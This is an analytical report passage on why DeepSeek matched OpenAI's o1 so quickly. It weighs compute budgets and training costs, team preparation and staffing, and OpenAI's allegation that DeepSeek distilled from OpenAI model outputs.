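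OpenAI also released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Anyone who downloaded them could read their full chains of thought, which OpenAI still hid for its commercial models. OpenAI described the training of the gpt-oss models only in general terms, as similar to that of its commercial model o4-mini.

Anthropic and Google moved towards OpenAI's policy on traces. Anthropic showed users the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but with Claude 4 in May it began replacing the longest passages with summaries written by a smaller model. Google had let developers read the raw reasoning of its Gemini models but switched to summaries the same month. Some developers complained that they could no longer see why a prompt had failed. Hiding the traces makes distillation harder, but releasing the model still shows that it works.

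Developers of open models published more. Alibaba described the training of its Qwen3 models in May 2025. In June, the French company Mistral described how it trained Magistral, its first reasoning model, including its changes to GRPO. DeepSeek published a longer account of R1 in *Nature* in September.

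## The view that compute decides who leads

A developer that knows how to train a reasoning model still has to pay for the chips. In late 2024 several companies could afford to, and some writers thought this was the main reason DeepSeek caught up so soon. They expected the cost of training to rise and the lead to return to whoever could spend the most.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published in late January 2025, about a week after R1 came out. His argument rests on how training costs relate to results.

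Spending more on training gives steadily better models. In Amodei's invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better designs and chips also keep lowering the price of any given result, by his guess to about a quarter of what it was a year earlier. Companies put the savings into larger training runs because a smarter model is worth so much. Occasionally they also find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

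A new kind of training is cheap to improve at first. Amodei wrote that raising reinforcement learning spending from $100,000 to $1 million, which many companies can afford, was enough for huge gains. He called this moment a "crossover point", when several companies could build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained one. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true", because companies were already working to raise their reinforcement learning spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

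Amodei had a stake in the question. Anthropic competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which he wanted to tighten. But he knew what such training costs. He guessed that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", and the figure DeepSeek published nearly eight months later supported this guess.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, gave the same explanation that week. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that reasoning offered larger gains for less compute than pretraining did, so DeepSeek could replicate o1's methods sooner than usual. They expected "the time gap between matching capabilities to increase" as developers learned to scale the new training.

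In June 2025 Patel and Kourabi, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, explained why chips would matter more as reinforcement learning grew. The model attempts each question many times, and chips have to generate the text of every attempt. A company with fewer chips makes fewer attempts, prepares data more slowly and waits longer for experiments. They thought this would make little difference in 2025, when such training used only tens of thousands of chips, but would hold back Chinese developers later. They reported that DeepSeek was already serving its models very slowly, at about 20 tokens a second, to save chips for its own research.

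DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had also named chips as his company's main constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### What R1 and its base model cost

DeepSeek published the cost of V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the cost of R1 in the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The R1 figure appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, and *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (CTV News) described it as the company's first estimate. Both papers count GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market, and assume a rental price of $2 an hour.

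| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training for tasks | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: generating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: remaining training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Turning the base model, V3, into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the total for both models. R1-Zero, which had already reached o1's level in mathematics, took 3.4% of the total. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which took about eight weeks of computing. The R1 work would have taken three days on that cluster, but DeepSeek used 512 chips for it.

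Outside calculations support the V3 figure, which many people doubted. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplied V3's 37 billion active weights by its 14.8 trillion training tokens and by six operations per weight per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At that total, DeepSeek's chips would have run at about 23% of their top speed. Epoch AI considered this slow, if anything, and so saw no sign that DeepSeek had understated the cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

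Epoch AI also estimated that R1's additional training cost about $1 million, months before DeepSeek published its own figure. DeepSeek had not yet said how many attempts it used per training step, so Epoch AI assumed the settings from DeepSeek's earlier GRPO paper, which were 64 attempts at each of 1,024 questions. Over 8,000 steps, that makes 524 million attempts, but R1-Zero's training actually used about 5.3 million.

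Epoch AI had therefore assumed about a hundred times too many attempts, yet its cost estimate was only about three times too high, probably because it also assumed the chips would work as efficiently as in pretraining. Generating long answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, so DeepSeek got far less calculation out of each hour. Measured in calculations rather than chip time, reinforcement learning was probably well under 5% of the total.

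### What the sums leave out

The table covers only the training runs that produced the released models. DeepSeek says V3's total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. R1's total excludes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-weight model. The table also omits the failed attempts with smaller models, tree search and process reward models. Neither total includes salaries. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, over four times the reported cost of training R1.

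Research computing usually costs much more than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs made up an estimated 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing bill in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The Chinese companies' figures cover different twelve-month periods. If DeepSeek's $5.9 million was a similar share, its research computing for these models cost between $26 million and $61 million. This is a rough estimate, since DeepSeek also trained other models and may have divided its spending differently.

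The price of $2 an hour also doesn't show what it cost to own the chips, and outsiders disagree about how many DeepSeek had. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would be mostly H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with later export rules. DeepSeek shared the Hopper chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and they were used for trading as well as AI. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate.

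Amodei repeated the figure of 50,000 chips but warned that it was unconfirmed. He also corrected his earlier statement that all of them were H100s. The United States had never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so any H100s at DeepSeek would probably have been contraband. US export controls had allowed the H800 until October 2023 and still allowed the H20 in January 2025. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

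DeepSeek's published runs needed far fewer than 50,000 chips. V3's cluster would be about 4% of a fleet that size, and even the upper estimate of $61 million for research would rent only about 3,500 chips for a year. DeepSeek could still own 50,000, since companies also use chips to serve customers, and many may stand idle between experiments. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its first paper because the figure would show that it owned more chips than people thought. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for R1, which doesn't show that.

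The disputed chip count affects what can be learned from R1 about compute. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, it was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies, by Amodei's estimate, and its strong model should be no surprise. If it had a few thousand, it caught up with far fewer chips than its competitors had. In either case, R1's reinforcement learning was cheap enough for a much poorer company.

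### How reinforcement learning budgets grew

In a chart in its April 2025 presentation, OpenAI reported using ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. It did not say whether this meant all training or only reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it meant only reinforcement learning. The chart includes an early version of o1 that scored around 25% on the AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model pretrained with so little compute would have solved almost none of these problems, so the axis probably leaves pretraining out. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My*, had also attributed o3 to further scaling of reinforcement learning.

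OpenAI may have relied on this scaling for longer than that. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI has not published enough about its base models for outsiders to check this.

Other developers' figures are scattered and use different units.

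| Model | Developer | Year | Reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, including R1-Zero | DeepSeek | 2025 | At most 147,000 H800-hours, about 5% of all its training |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | 2025 | 140,000 H100-hours, under 1% of its base model's pretraining |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | 2025 | About 460 million tokens, under 0.01% of pretraining |
| o3 | OpenAI | 2025 | Ten times o1's; no absolute figure |
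| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | About as much as pretraining |
| Composer 1.5 | Cursor | 2026 | More than its base model's pretraining |

The figures for Nvidia and Microsoft are Epoch AI's estimates from those companies' technical reports. These small amounts of compute are a misleading guide to how much the leaders use, because Nvidia first trained its models on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft trained its on o3-mini's. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 that the model had used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as its predecessor.

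Cursor, which makes a code editor, says it increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the agency Digital Applied. The claim compares the two stages of training one model, whose base may have been much cheaper than the largest ones, so it does not show how much the biggest companies spend.

Even so, spending on reinforcement learning was clearly rising. In January 2025 it added little to DeepSeek's costs, and within six months one large developer was spending as much on it as on pretraining. But in June 2025 Patel and Kourabi still described most laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as small compared with pretraining.

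Growth at this pace can't last long. A $294,000 budget that grew tenfold every three to five months would pass $290 million within 9 to 15 months. Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning might reach the scale of the largest training runs within a year if jumps like the one from o1 to o3 continued. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

### Objections

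Amodei's condition that a company must start from a strong pretrained model may matter more than the rest of his argument. Epoch AI called a good, cheap and fast base model "most of the difficulty" in making DeepSeek's method work. DeepSeek spent 19 times as many GPU-hours training V3 as turning it into R1.

This objection does not wholly contradict the compute view, since developers need a great deal of compute to make a base model. But DeepSeek made V3 with much less than others had used. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than V3, with 30.8 million GPU-hours on faster chips, eleven times V3's total. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings commentary, argues that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently.

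Amodei replied that V3's savings were ordinary. If the cost of a given result falls to a quarter each year, a company can match a year-old model for a quarter of the price. He judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in training cost, which lowers the expected price to an eighth. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3's $5.6 million was "on-trend at best". His figures for the trend and for V3's shortfall are reasonable guesses. Epoch AI independently placed DeepSeek about six months behind the leading laboratories in software efficiency.

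Companies with more compute than DeepSeek also did not all follow o1 faster. Google was faster, but Anthropic and Meta were slower. Patel and colleagues noted that Google's model beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google had published, at a lower price. This mixed record is consistent with Amodei's argument, because he claimed that money briefly did not matter. But then the o1 episode can support only his point about how cheap the new training was, and it is not evidence that the biggest spenders win once that training becomes expensive.

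A follower may also need much less compute than the leader did. Denain and Wu note that followers can skip many of the experiments that a developer at the frontier has to run. If so, a larger share of followers' research compute would go to final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. The Nvidia and Microsoft models are better evidence that followers need less compute, because their developers first trained them on other models' traces and then got strong reasoning with small reinforcement learning budgets.

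Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data on this are thin and that efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. Both positions are bad news for a company that hopes to lead by spending, because an expensive run gains it little if Ord is right, and competitors can soon repeat the run for much less if Epoch AI is right.

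### A prediction that later data can test

Amodei and SemiAnalysis both imply that lags should lengthen as budgets grow. A simple calculation shows when this follows. Suppose a leader spends B on a training run and a follower can spend at most C. If C is as large as B, money does not delay the follower. If C is smaller, the follower has to wait until better methods and chips have reduced the cost of the same result from B to C. When the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is:

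```
W = log(B / C) / log(g)
```

If a follower can spend $50 million, and a leader starts at $1 million and multiplies its spending by ten every four months (roughly the pace from o1 to o3), Amodei's estimate of g = 4 gives the following waits.

| Months from the start | Leader's spending (B) | B / C | Follower's wait (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 0.02 | None |
| 4 | $10 million | 0.2 | None |
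| 8 | $100 million | 2 | 6 months |
| 12 | $1 billion | 20 | 26 months |

The follower's smaller budget makes no difference for eight months, then suddenly matters a great deal. The wait is sensitive to g. If costs fell tenfold each year, the last figure would be about 16 months. W also leaves out the time a follower needs to work out the method and run the training, which must account for most of DeepSeek's 130 days.

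Only the ratio B / C matters, so growing budgets do not lengthen the lag if followers' budgets grow just as fast. Amodei expected the ratio to increase between the United States and China. He thought that several American companies would have millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and that well-enforced export controls could keep Chinese companies from getting as many.

One can test the prediction by measuring each lag the same way as for o1, from the published score to the release of a matching model. If the prediction is right, the lag should rise above 130 days for advances that depend mainly on larger reinforcement learning runs, and it should rise most for the followers whose budgets have fallen furthest behind. Fewer companies should also be able to match the best model. If lags stay near 130 days or shrink while the gap in spending widens, the prediction is wrong.

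Longer lags alone would not prove this view right, because developers also began hiding more of their models' reasoning in 2025, which could slow followers too. Comparing followers with large and small compute budgets can separate the two causes. If compute is the obstacle, companies with budgets like the leader's should still catch up in a few months while the others fall behind, whereas secrecy should slow both groups. Most of the budgets would have to be estimated, since few developers publish them and OpenAI has given no absolute figure even for o1.

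## The view that skilled, prepared teams made the difference

Google, Anthropic and Meta had more chips than DeepSeek and read the same o1 announcement on the same day. Of the three, only Google released a reasoning model before R1, and it did so after DeepSeek's preview. This view holds that several companies had the clues, the published research and the money, so the difference in speed came from their people. The quick followers had teams that had already built most of what they needed by September 2024 and knew how to combine it.

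Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, argue that export controls and spending on chips are not enough to counter the strength of China's researchers. Some people in the Chinese industry gave a similar explanation at a private meeting of dozens of researchers and investors, held six days after R1 came out. According to a summary of the meeting, translated by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*, the company's core advantage is its research culture. The summary also suggests that DeepSeek gained from giving up images to work only on language.

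### What DeepSeek had ready

DeepSeek could not have built R1 from nothing in 130 days. Training V3 took about 57 days of computing, and the runs that then turned its base model into R1 took about 12 more. That would have left about 61 days for designing V3, collecting its data, writing the software, testing the models and writing the paper.

DeepSeek had done much of this work earlier in 2024, as its papers from that year show.

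| Date | Model | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM, up to 67 billion weights | A first general-purpose model and a dataset of two trillion tokens |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | GRPO and a large set of mathematics questions |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 236 billion | The basic design of V3, and reinforcement learning on a very large model |
| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, built on V2 | Six trillion more tokens of training, aimed mainly at code |

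V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the memory a model needs to keep track of the text so far. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93% less of this memory than the company's 67-billion-weight model and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. DeepSeek wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but the design also suited reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, because that training consists largely of generating text.

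DeepSeek was probably preparing or already training V3 when OpenAI announced o1. V3's training data run to July 2024, and DeepSeek released the model that December, but the company has not published when training began.

Training R1-Zero also required unusual software. A very large model, spread over many chips, had to write thousands of attempts at a time, and the system had to grade them, then update the weights and reload them for the next round. Four months before o1, DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning in the last stage of training V2, a model about a third of V3's size. That was ordinary assistant training, probably with much shorter answers, but few companies outside the largest had done it at that scale.

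In July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication Waves that the company was betting on three directions, the first of which was mathematics and code. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he compared mathematics and code to Go and called them "closed, verifiable systems where high levels of intelligence can be self-taught". This is close to the idea behind R1-Zero, but Liang did not mention long chains of thought, so the interview does not show that DeepSeek had the whole method.

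### Who did what

In a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company describes what each of its 18 core contributors did.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Showing that rewards for correct final answers bring out long chains of thought; creating R1-Zero | Peiyi Wang, Daya Guo |
| Proposing GRPO, writing its first version, and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics | Junxiao Song |
| Refining GRPO | Peiyi Wang, Runxin Xu |
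| Raising GRPO's clipping limit and showing that this mattered | Zhibin Gou, with Zhihong Shao and Junxiao Song |
| Data, rewards and tests for code | Qihao Zhu, Z.F. Wu, Dejian Yang |
| Data, rewards and tests for mathematics | Zhihong Shao, Zhibin Gou, Junxiao Song |
| Data, rewards and tests for other tasks | Peiyi Wang, Ruoyu Zhang, Runxin Xu, Yu Wu |
| Leading the data labelling | Zhuoshu Li, Yu Wu |
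| Building the reinforcement learning software and keeping it stable | Xiao Bi, Xingkai Yu, Shirong Ma, Xiaokang Zhang, Haowei Zhang, Ziyi Gao |

Six of the 18 worked on the software, compared with three who proposed or refined the basic algorithm. Song both proposed GRPO and brought in the rule-based check that made it work so well. DeepSeek does not say when he brought in the check. If it was before September 2024, DeepSeek had the essential combination before o1 was announced, but if it was later, OpenAI's announcement may have prompted it.

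The clipping limit, the ε in GRPO's formula, is a good example of know-how that nobody could have learned from OpenAI's announcement. A team can find the right setting only by running the training and seeing what goes wrong. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a token in a correct attempt keeps earning credit until it is 11 times as likely as before. With ε at 0.2, the credit stops at 1.2 times. DeepSeek found that a low limit cut off the training signal for many tokens and made the model worse, while too high a limit could make training unstable.

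Many of these people had worked together before. Zegart and Johnston found 31 researchers who co-wrote all five DeepSeek papers in their study. Eight of R1's 18 core contributors are among them. All four core contributors to Coder-V2 were also core contributors to R1. DeepSeek marks five of R1's nearly 200 authors as having left the company, none of them core contributors.

### How experienced the staff were

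Liang has consistently said that he hires beginners. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes him as saying in 2023 that people who had graduated that year or in the previous one or two years filled most of the core technical positions. In July 2024, an interviewer asked him about a remark by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that DeepSeek had hired "inscrutable wizards". Liang replied that there were none, and described new graduates of top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. He also said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad.

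Zegart and Johnston dispute the view that DeepSeek's team was untested. They found records for 211 of its 223 authors in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers. The 31 regulars had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1 system card. Of the 201 DeepSeek authors with known employers or universities, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had at some point been at an American one.

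The citation comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets DeepSeek's most regular authors against everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors is 249, below OpenAI's. The underlying records may also be unreliable, since OpenAlex assigns papers to people largely by software and many Chinese researchers' names are identical in Latin letters. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, call such identifiers a preliminary solution to the problem of telling authors apart.

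Some of the career histories appear to combine the records of several people. The institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies. One core contributor to R1 is listed at a drug research firm in Britain. The study shows Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, while Waves describes him as a founder with an entirely local background. DeepSeek's authors have an average of 61 publications and a median of 24, a gap that a few merged records could produce.

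Merging two people's records credits one person with both people's papers, citations and countries. If this is the main error, the study exaggerates how established the staff were and how many had worked abroad, and the true share who had never left China is higher than 55%. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers 356 authors of seven papers and puts that share at 53.5%, but the larger sample doesn't fix the problem if the names come from the same catalogue.

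The two accounts of the staff are partly compatible. WIRED reports that many of DeepSeek's recruits had published in leading journals or won awards at international conferences but had no industry experience. A researcher can be new to a company and still have spent five years on language models. DeepSeek also began with more than new graduates. It grew out of the AI research branch of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. Liang said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that many of the fund's original team had worked on AI.

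### Liang on secrets and teams

In the July 2024 interview, Liang gave his fullest account of why he publishes. Asked whether competitors would soon copy multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had just made public, he answered that any advantage from keeping technology closed is temporary and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's protection was its staff, who gained know-how as they worked and formed an organisation that could innovate. He added that the company lost nothing by publishing and that researchers found it rewarding when others built on their work.

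"There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost," he said, giving Nvidia's chips as an example of a product that rivals can understand in theory but need years to reproduce. He said anyone at his own company could use its chips to try an idea without approval, and managers assigned more people and chips once an idea looked promising. Multi-head latent attention began as one young researcher's idea and then took a dedicated team months to get working.

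In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors for about four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. The Low Down, a business newsletter that published part of it in English, warns that he has not confirmed the recording. In it he says that only time and cost separate the companies that build models. He also calls the shortage of AI specialists temporary, and says new industries overcome such shortages in two or three years. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told investors that his staff were "regular people" whose strength was teamwork. *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t* (Royle, 2026) quotes him as saying that assigned work should take no more than half of an employee's time.

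Liang's remarks count against the view that R1 came from rare talent. He thinks other companies can train such people quickly, and that DeepSeek's advantage is how its people work together. He has an interest in saying so, because praising individuals would help competitors recruit them, and in 2026 he was also asking investors for money. But his account fits the contributor notes, where most tasks belong to groups and the same small group appears repeatedly.

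### The followers compared

If preparation mattered more than chips, the companies with the most compute should not have consistently been the fastest. The table shows how many days after 12 September 2024 each of the seven best-known followers first showed a reasoning model in public, including previews. The compute column is a rough guide based on companies' statements and outside guesses.

| Company | Days | Compute at the time |
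|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 69 (R1: 130) | Between about 13,000 and 50,000 Nvidia chips, depending on who is estimating |
| Alibaba | 76 | A large cloud company, probably well above DeepSeek |
| Moonshot AI | Under 80 (k0-math, November 2024; Kimi k1.5: 130) | A start-up, probably among the smallest of the seven |
| Google | Under 99 | One of the largest stocks in the world, including chips of its own design |
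| xAI | 158 (Grok 3) | A cluster of at least 100,000 H100s |
| Anthropic | 165 | Rented from Amazon and Google, probably well above DeepSeek |
| Meta | None by April 2025, after more than 200 | Expected the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024 |

Participants in a meeting that Schneider and colleagues translated rejected the estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 GPUs. They counted 10,000 older A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s.

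Compute does not predict the order. Google and Meta, which probably had the most compute, came fourth and last, while DeepSeek and Moonshot came ahead of xAI and Anthropic with far fewer chips. The closest comparison to DeepSeek is xAI, which was also founded in 2023 but took more than twice as long to show a reasoning model. xAI probably spent part of that time training a much larger base model on a new cluster.

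The three Chinese companies took the first three places. If all seven companies had finished in random order, the probability of this would be 1 in 35, or about 3%, because three companies can occupy 35 different sets of places. Even this figure overstates the evidence, since the split between Chinese and American companies is one of many patterns a reader could pick out after seeing the results.

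The order also depends on which releases count as following o1. Alibaba's preview scored about as well on the AIME as o1-preview, which scored far below the full o1. Moonshot's k0-math handled only mathematics, and counting Kimi k1.5 instead would put the company behind Google. Google released an experimental model early, while Anthropic's first reasoning model was a finished commercial product. A company that releases its work at an early stage appears weeks or months earlier in the table without having worked any faster.

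The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement for every company, although they did not all start work at the same time. Suppose one company began in mid-March 2024 and needed 250 days, and another began on the day of the announcement and needed 150. The first would appear at about day 66 and the second at day 150, so the slower team would look more than twice as fast. Moonshot had seen long chains of thought succeed at arithmetic more than a year before it released Kimi k1.5, and Google had published much of the early research on reasoning. Neither has said when it began serious work on a competitor to o1.

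The seven companies also differed in how much they wanted a reasoning model. DeepSeek had no big consumer product to maintain and had already bet on mathematics and code. When asked why OpenAI and Anthropic had not worked in DeepSeek's direction, participants at the January meeting suggested that the two companies might have judged other uses of their compute more valuable. A less flattering explanation of DeepSeek's speed, also offered at the meeting, was that the task was not particularly hard because reasoning models kept much the same architecture as earlier models.

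Preparation is also hard to measure without looking at the result. DeepSeek looks well prepared partly because it succeeded and published its earlier work, so anyone can trace R1 back to GRPO and V2. Meta had published research on language models for years, and its researchers could read the same papers as DeepSeek's, yet its reasoning model came much later. Anthropic publishes little about how it trains its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether its team was less prepared than DeepSeek's or only slower to release.

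## Whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs

If DeepSeek trained R1 on text written by OpenAI's models, its own skill and preparation would explain less of its speed. In January 2025 OpenAI and a White House official alleged that DeepSeek had done something like this. If R1 needed o1's outputs, the 130 days mainly show how much a follower gains from access to the leader's product, and are weak evidence of how long a method can be kept secret. OpenAI might then have held its lead longer by policing accounts. If R1 did not need them, DeepSeek found a working method while OpenAI's was still secret, and stricter control of o1's outputs would have made little difference.

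### What the allegation could mean

The word "distillation" covered three claims in this dispute, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | What would have happened | What it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| R1 learned from o1's reasoning traces | DeepSeek obtained o1's hidden working and trained on it | Most of R1's speed in mathematics and programming |
| DeepSeek trained on answers from other OpenAI models | DeepSeek collected answers from models such as GPT-4o and used them as examples of how an assistant should reply | Some of R1's style and general helpfulness |
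| The base model absorbed OpenAI-written text | DeepSeek crawled web pages where other people had posted ChatGPT's answers | A somewhat better base model, which other developers could get the same way |

Training on o1's traces or GPT-4o's answers would have been deliberate and would have broken OpenAI's terms of service, whereas absorbing text from the web requires no contact with OpenAI.

### What OpenAI and Sacks said

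David Sacks, President Trump's new adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", according to Entrepreneur. He was speaking on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release. He expected American companies to take steps against distillation over the next few months. He did not describe the evidence, which was OpenAI's.

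OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that week that it had proof DeepSeek had used its model for training, and that it was investigating with Microsoft. Its public statement was more general. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that companies based in China, and others, were "constantly trying to distill the models of leading U.S. AI companies". OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to identify such attempts and close the accounts involved. When Nolan asked for evidence about DeepSeek, OpenAI declined to give details.

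Outsiders had no evidence to check and could not tell which claim OpenAI was making. A record of accounts sending huge numbers of queries would be evidence, and only OpenAI was likely to have one. It would also show which models those accounts had used and when, but OpenAI disclosed neither. When it made the accusation, OpenAI also called for working closely with the US government to protect American models, so the accusation was useful to it politically as well as commercially.

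On the day Sacks spoke, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, credited DeepSeek with finding some of o1's core ideas independently. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI's complaint was about DeepSeek's use of ordinary answers. DeepSeek could have worked out the reinforcement learning for itself and still have used GPT-4o's replies to teach its models a polite conversational style. The rumours also fit this reading, since according to Nolan they began in December with V3, which does not reason at length.

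### DeepSeek's reply and the *Nature* review

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details about the kinds of data it had used. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, including any AI-written text already there.

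In the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training). It noticed that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and says the base model might have learned from them indirectly. It denies intentionally including OpenAI's output in the "cooldown phase" of pretraining, an unexplained term that presumably means the final stretch.

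DeepSeek doesn't say how much OpenAI-written text was in V3's pretraining data, and a tiny share could still be a lot. If one in a thousand of the 14.8 trillion tokens came from an OpenAI model, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than three times as many as in all 800,000 of R1's supervised examples. But this can't explain why DeepSeek was quicker to match o1 than Anthropic or Meta, which could crawl the same web pages. The pages also couldn't have contained o1's reasoning, because the data end in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1.

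Peer review only partly tested this account. DeepSeek writes that it uploaded its supervised and reinforcement learning data for the review, but the referees would have had to trust that the files were complete. It also writes that it is releasing the data to the public, but the revised paper has "xxx" where the address should be, and Scientific American reported that DeepSeek had not published its training data with the article.

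DeepSeek is also unusually silent about where its data come from. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on openness, gave it zero for disclosing how it crawls the web and found no information about how it acquires data. Someone asked on the code-sharing site GitHub what the company's crawler was called and got no reply. A critic of the *Nature* article asked in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* what standards should apply when developers publish large models as scientific achievements.

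Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That assessment is fair but limited, because journals rarely audit data. The models' behavior at each stage of training gives stronger reasons to believe DeepSeek about o1's traces.

### Whether R1 could have learned to reason from o1

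DeepSeek could not have bought o1's hidden traces. The few that OpenAI published total about 41,000 tokens, while R1's supervised examples in mathematics, programming, science and logic total about 4.1 billion. Generating that many tokens with o1 would have cost around $240,000 at list price, and DeepSeek would have received only the answers. DeepSeek reports spending $10,000 to make its own examples.

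o1's answers alone might have been useful. Nolan suggests that its step-by-step replies could be enough to help train a competitor, and GAIR, the Shanghai group that tried to rebuild o1 in public, trained a model on o1's answers that autumn. A follower also doesn't need billions of tokens. Some of the projects that distilled R1 got good results from about a thousand examples. At 6,500 tokens each, generating that many with o1 would have cost about $390. With a limit of 50 messages a week, a hundred ChatGPT subscriptions would have supplied 5,000 answers a week.

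DeepSeek had some access to OpenAI's models, although it says that o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China. Its results table has scores for o1-mini on several tests where the column for the full o1 is blank, including the 2024 Chinese olympiad, so it evidently ran o1-mini itself. It also used GPT-4 models to judge answers in its evaluations. Testing a model is ordinary practice and doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the difficulty of reaching o1's API is weak evidence that DeepSeek didn't learn from OpenAI's outputs.

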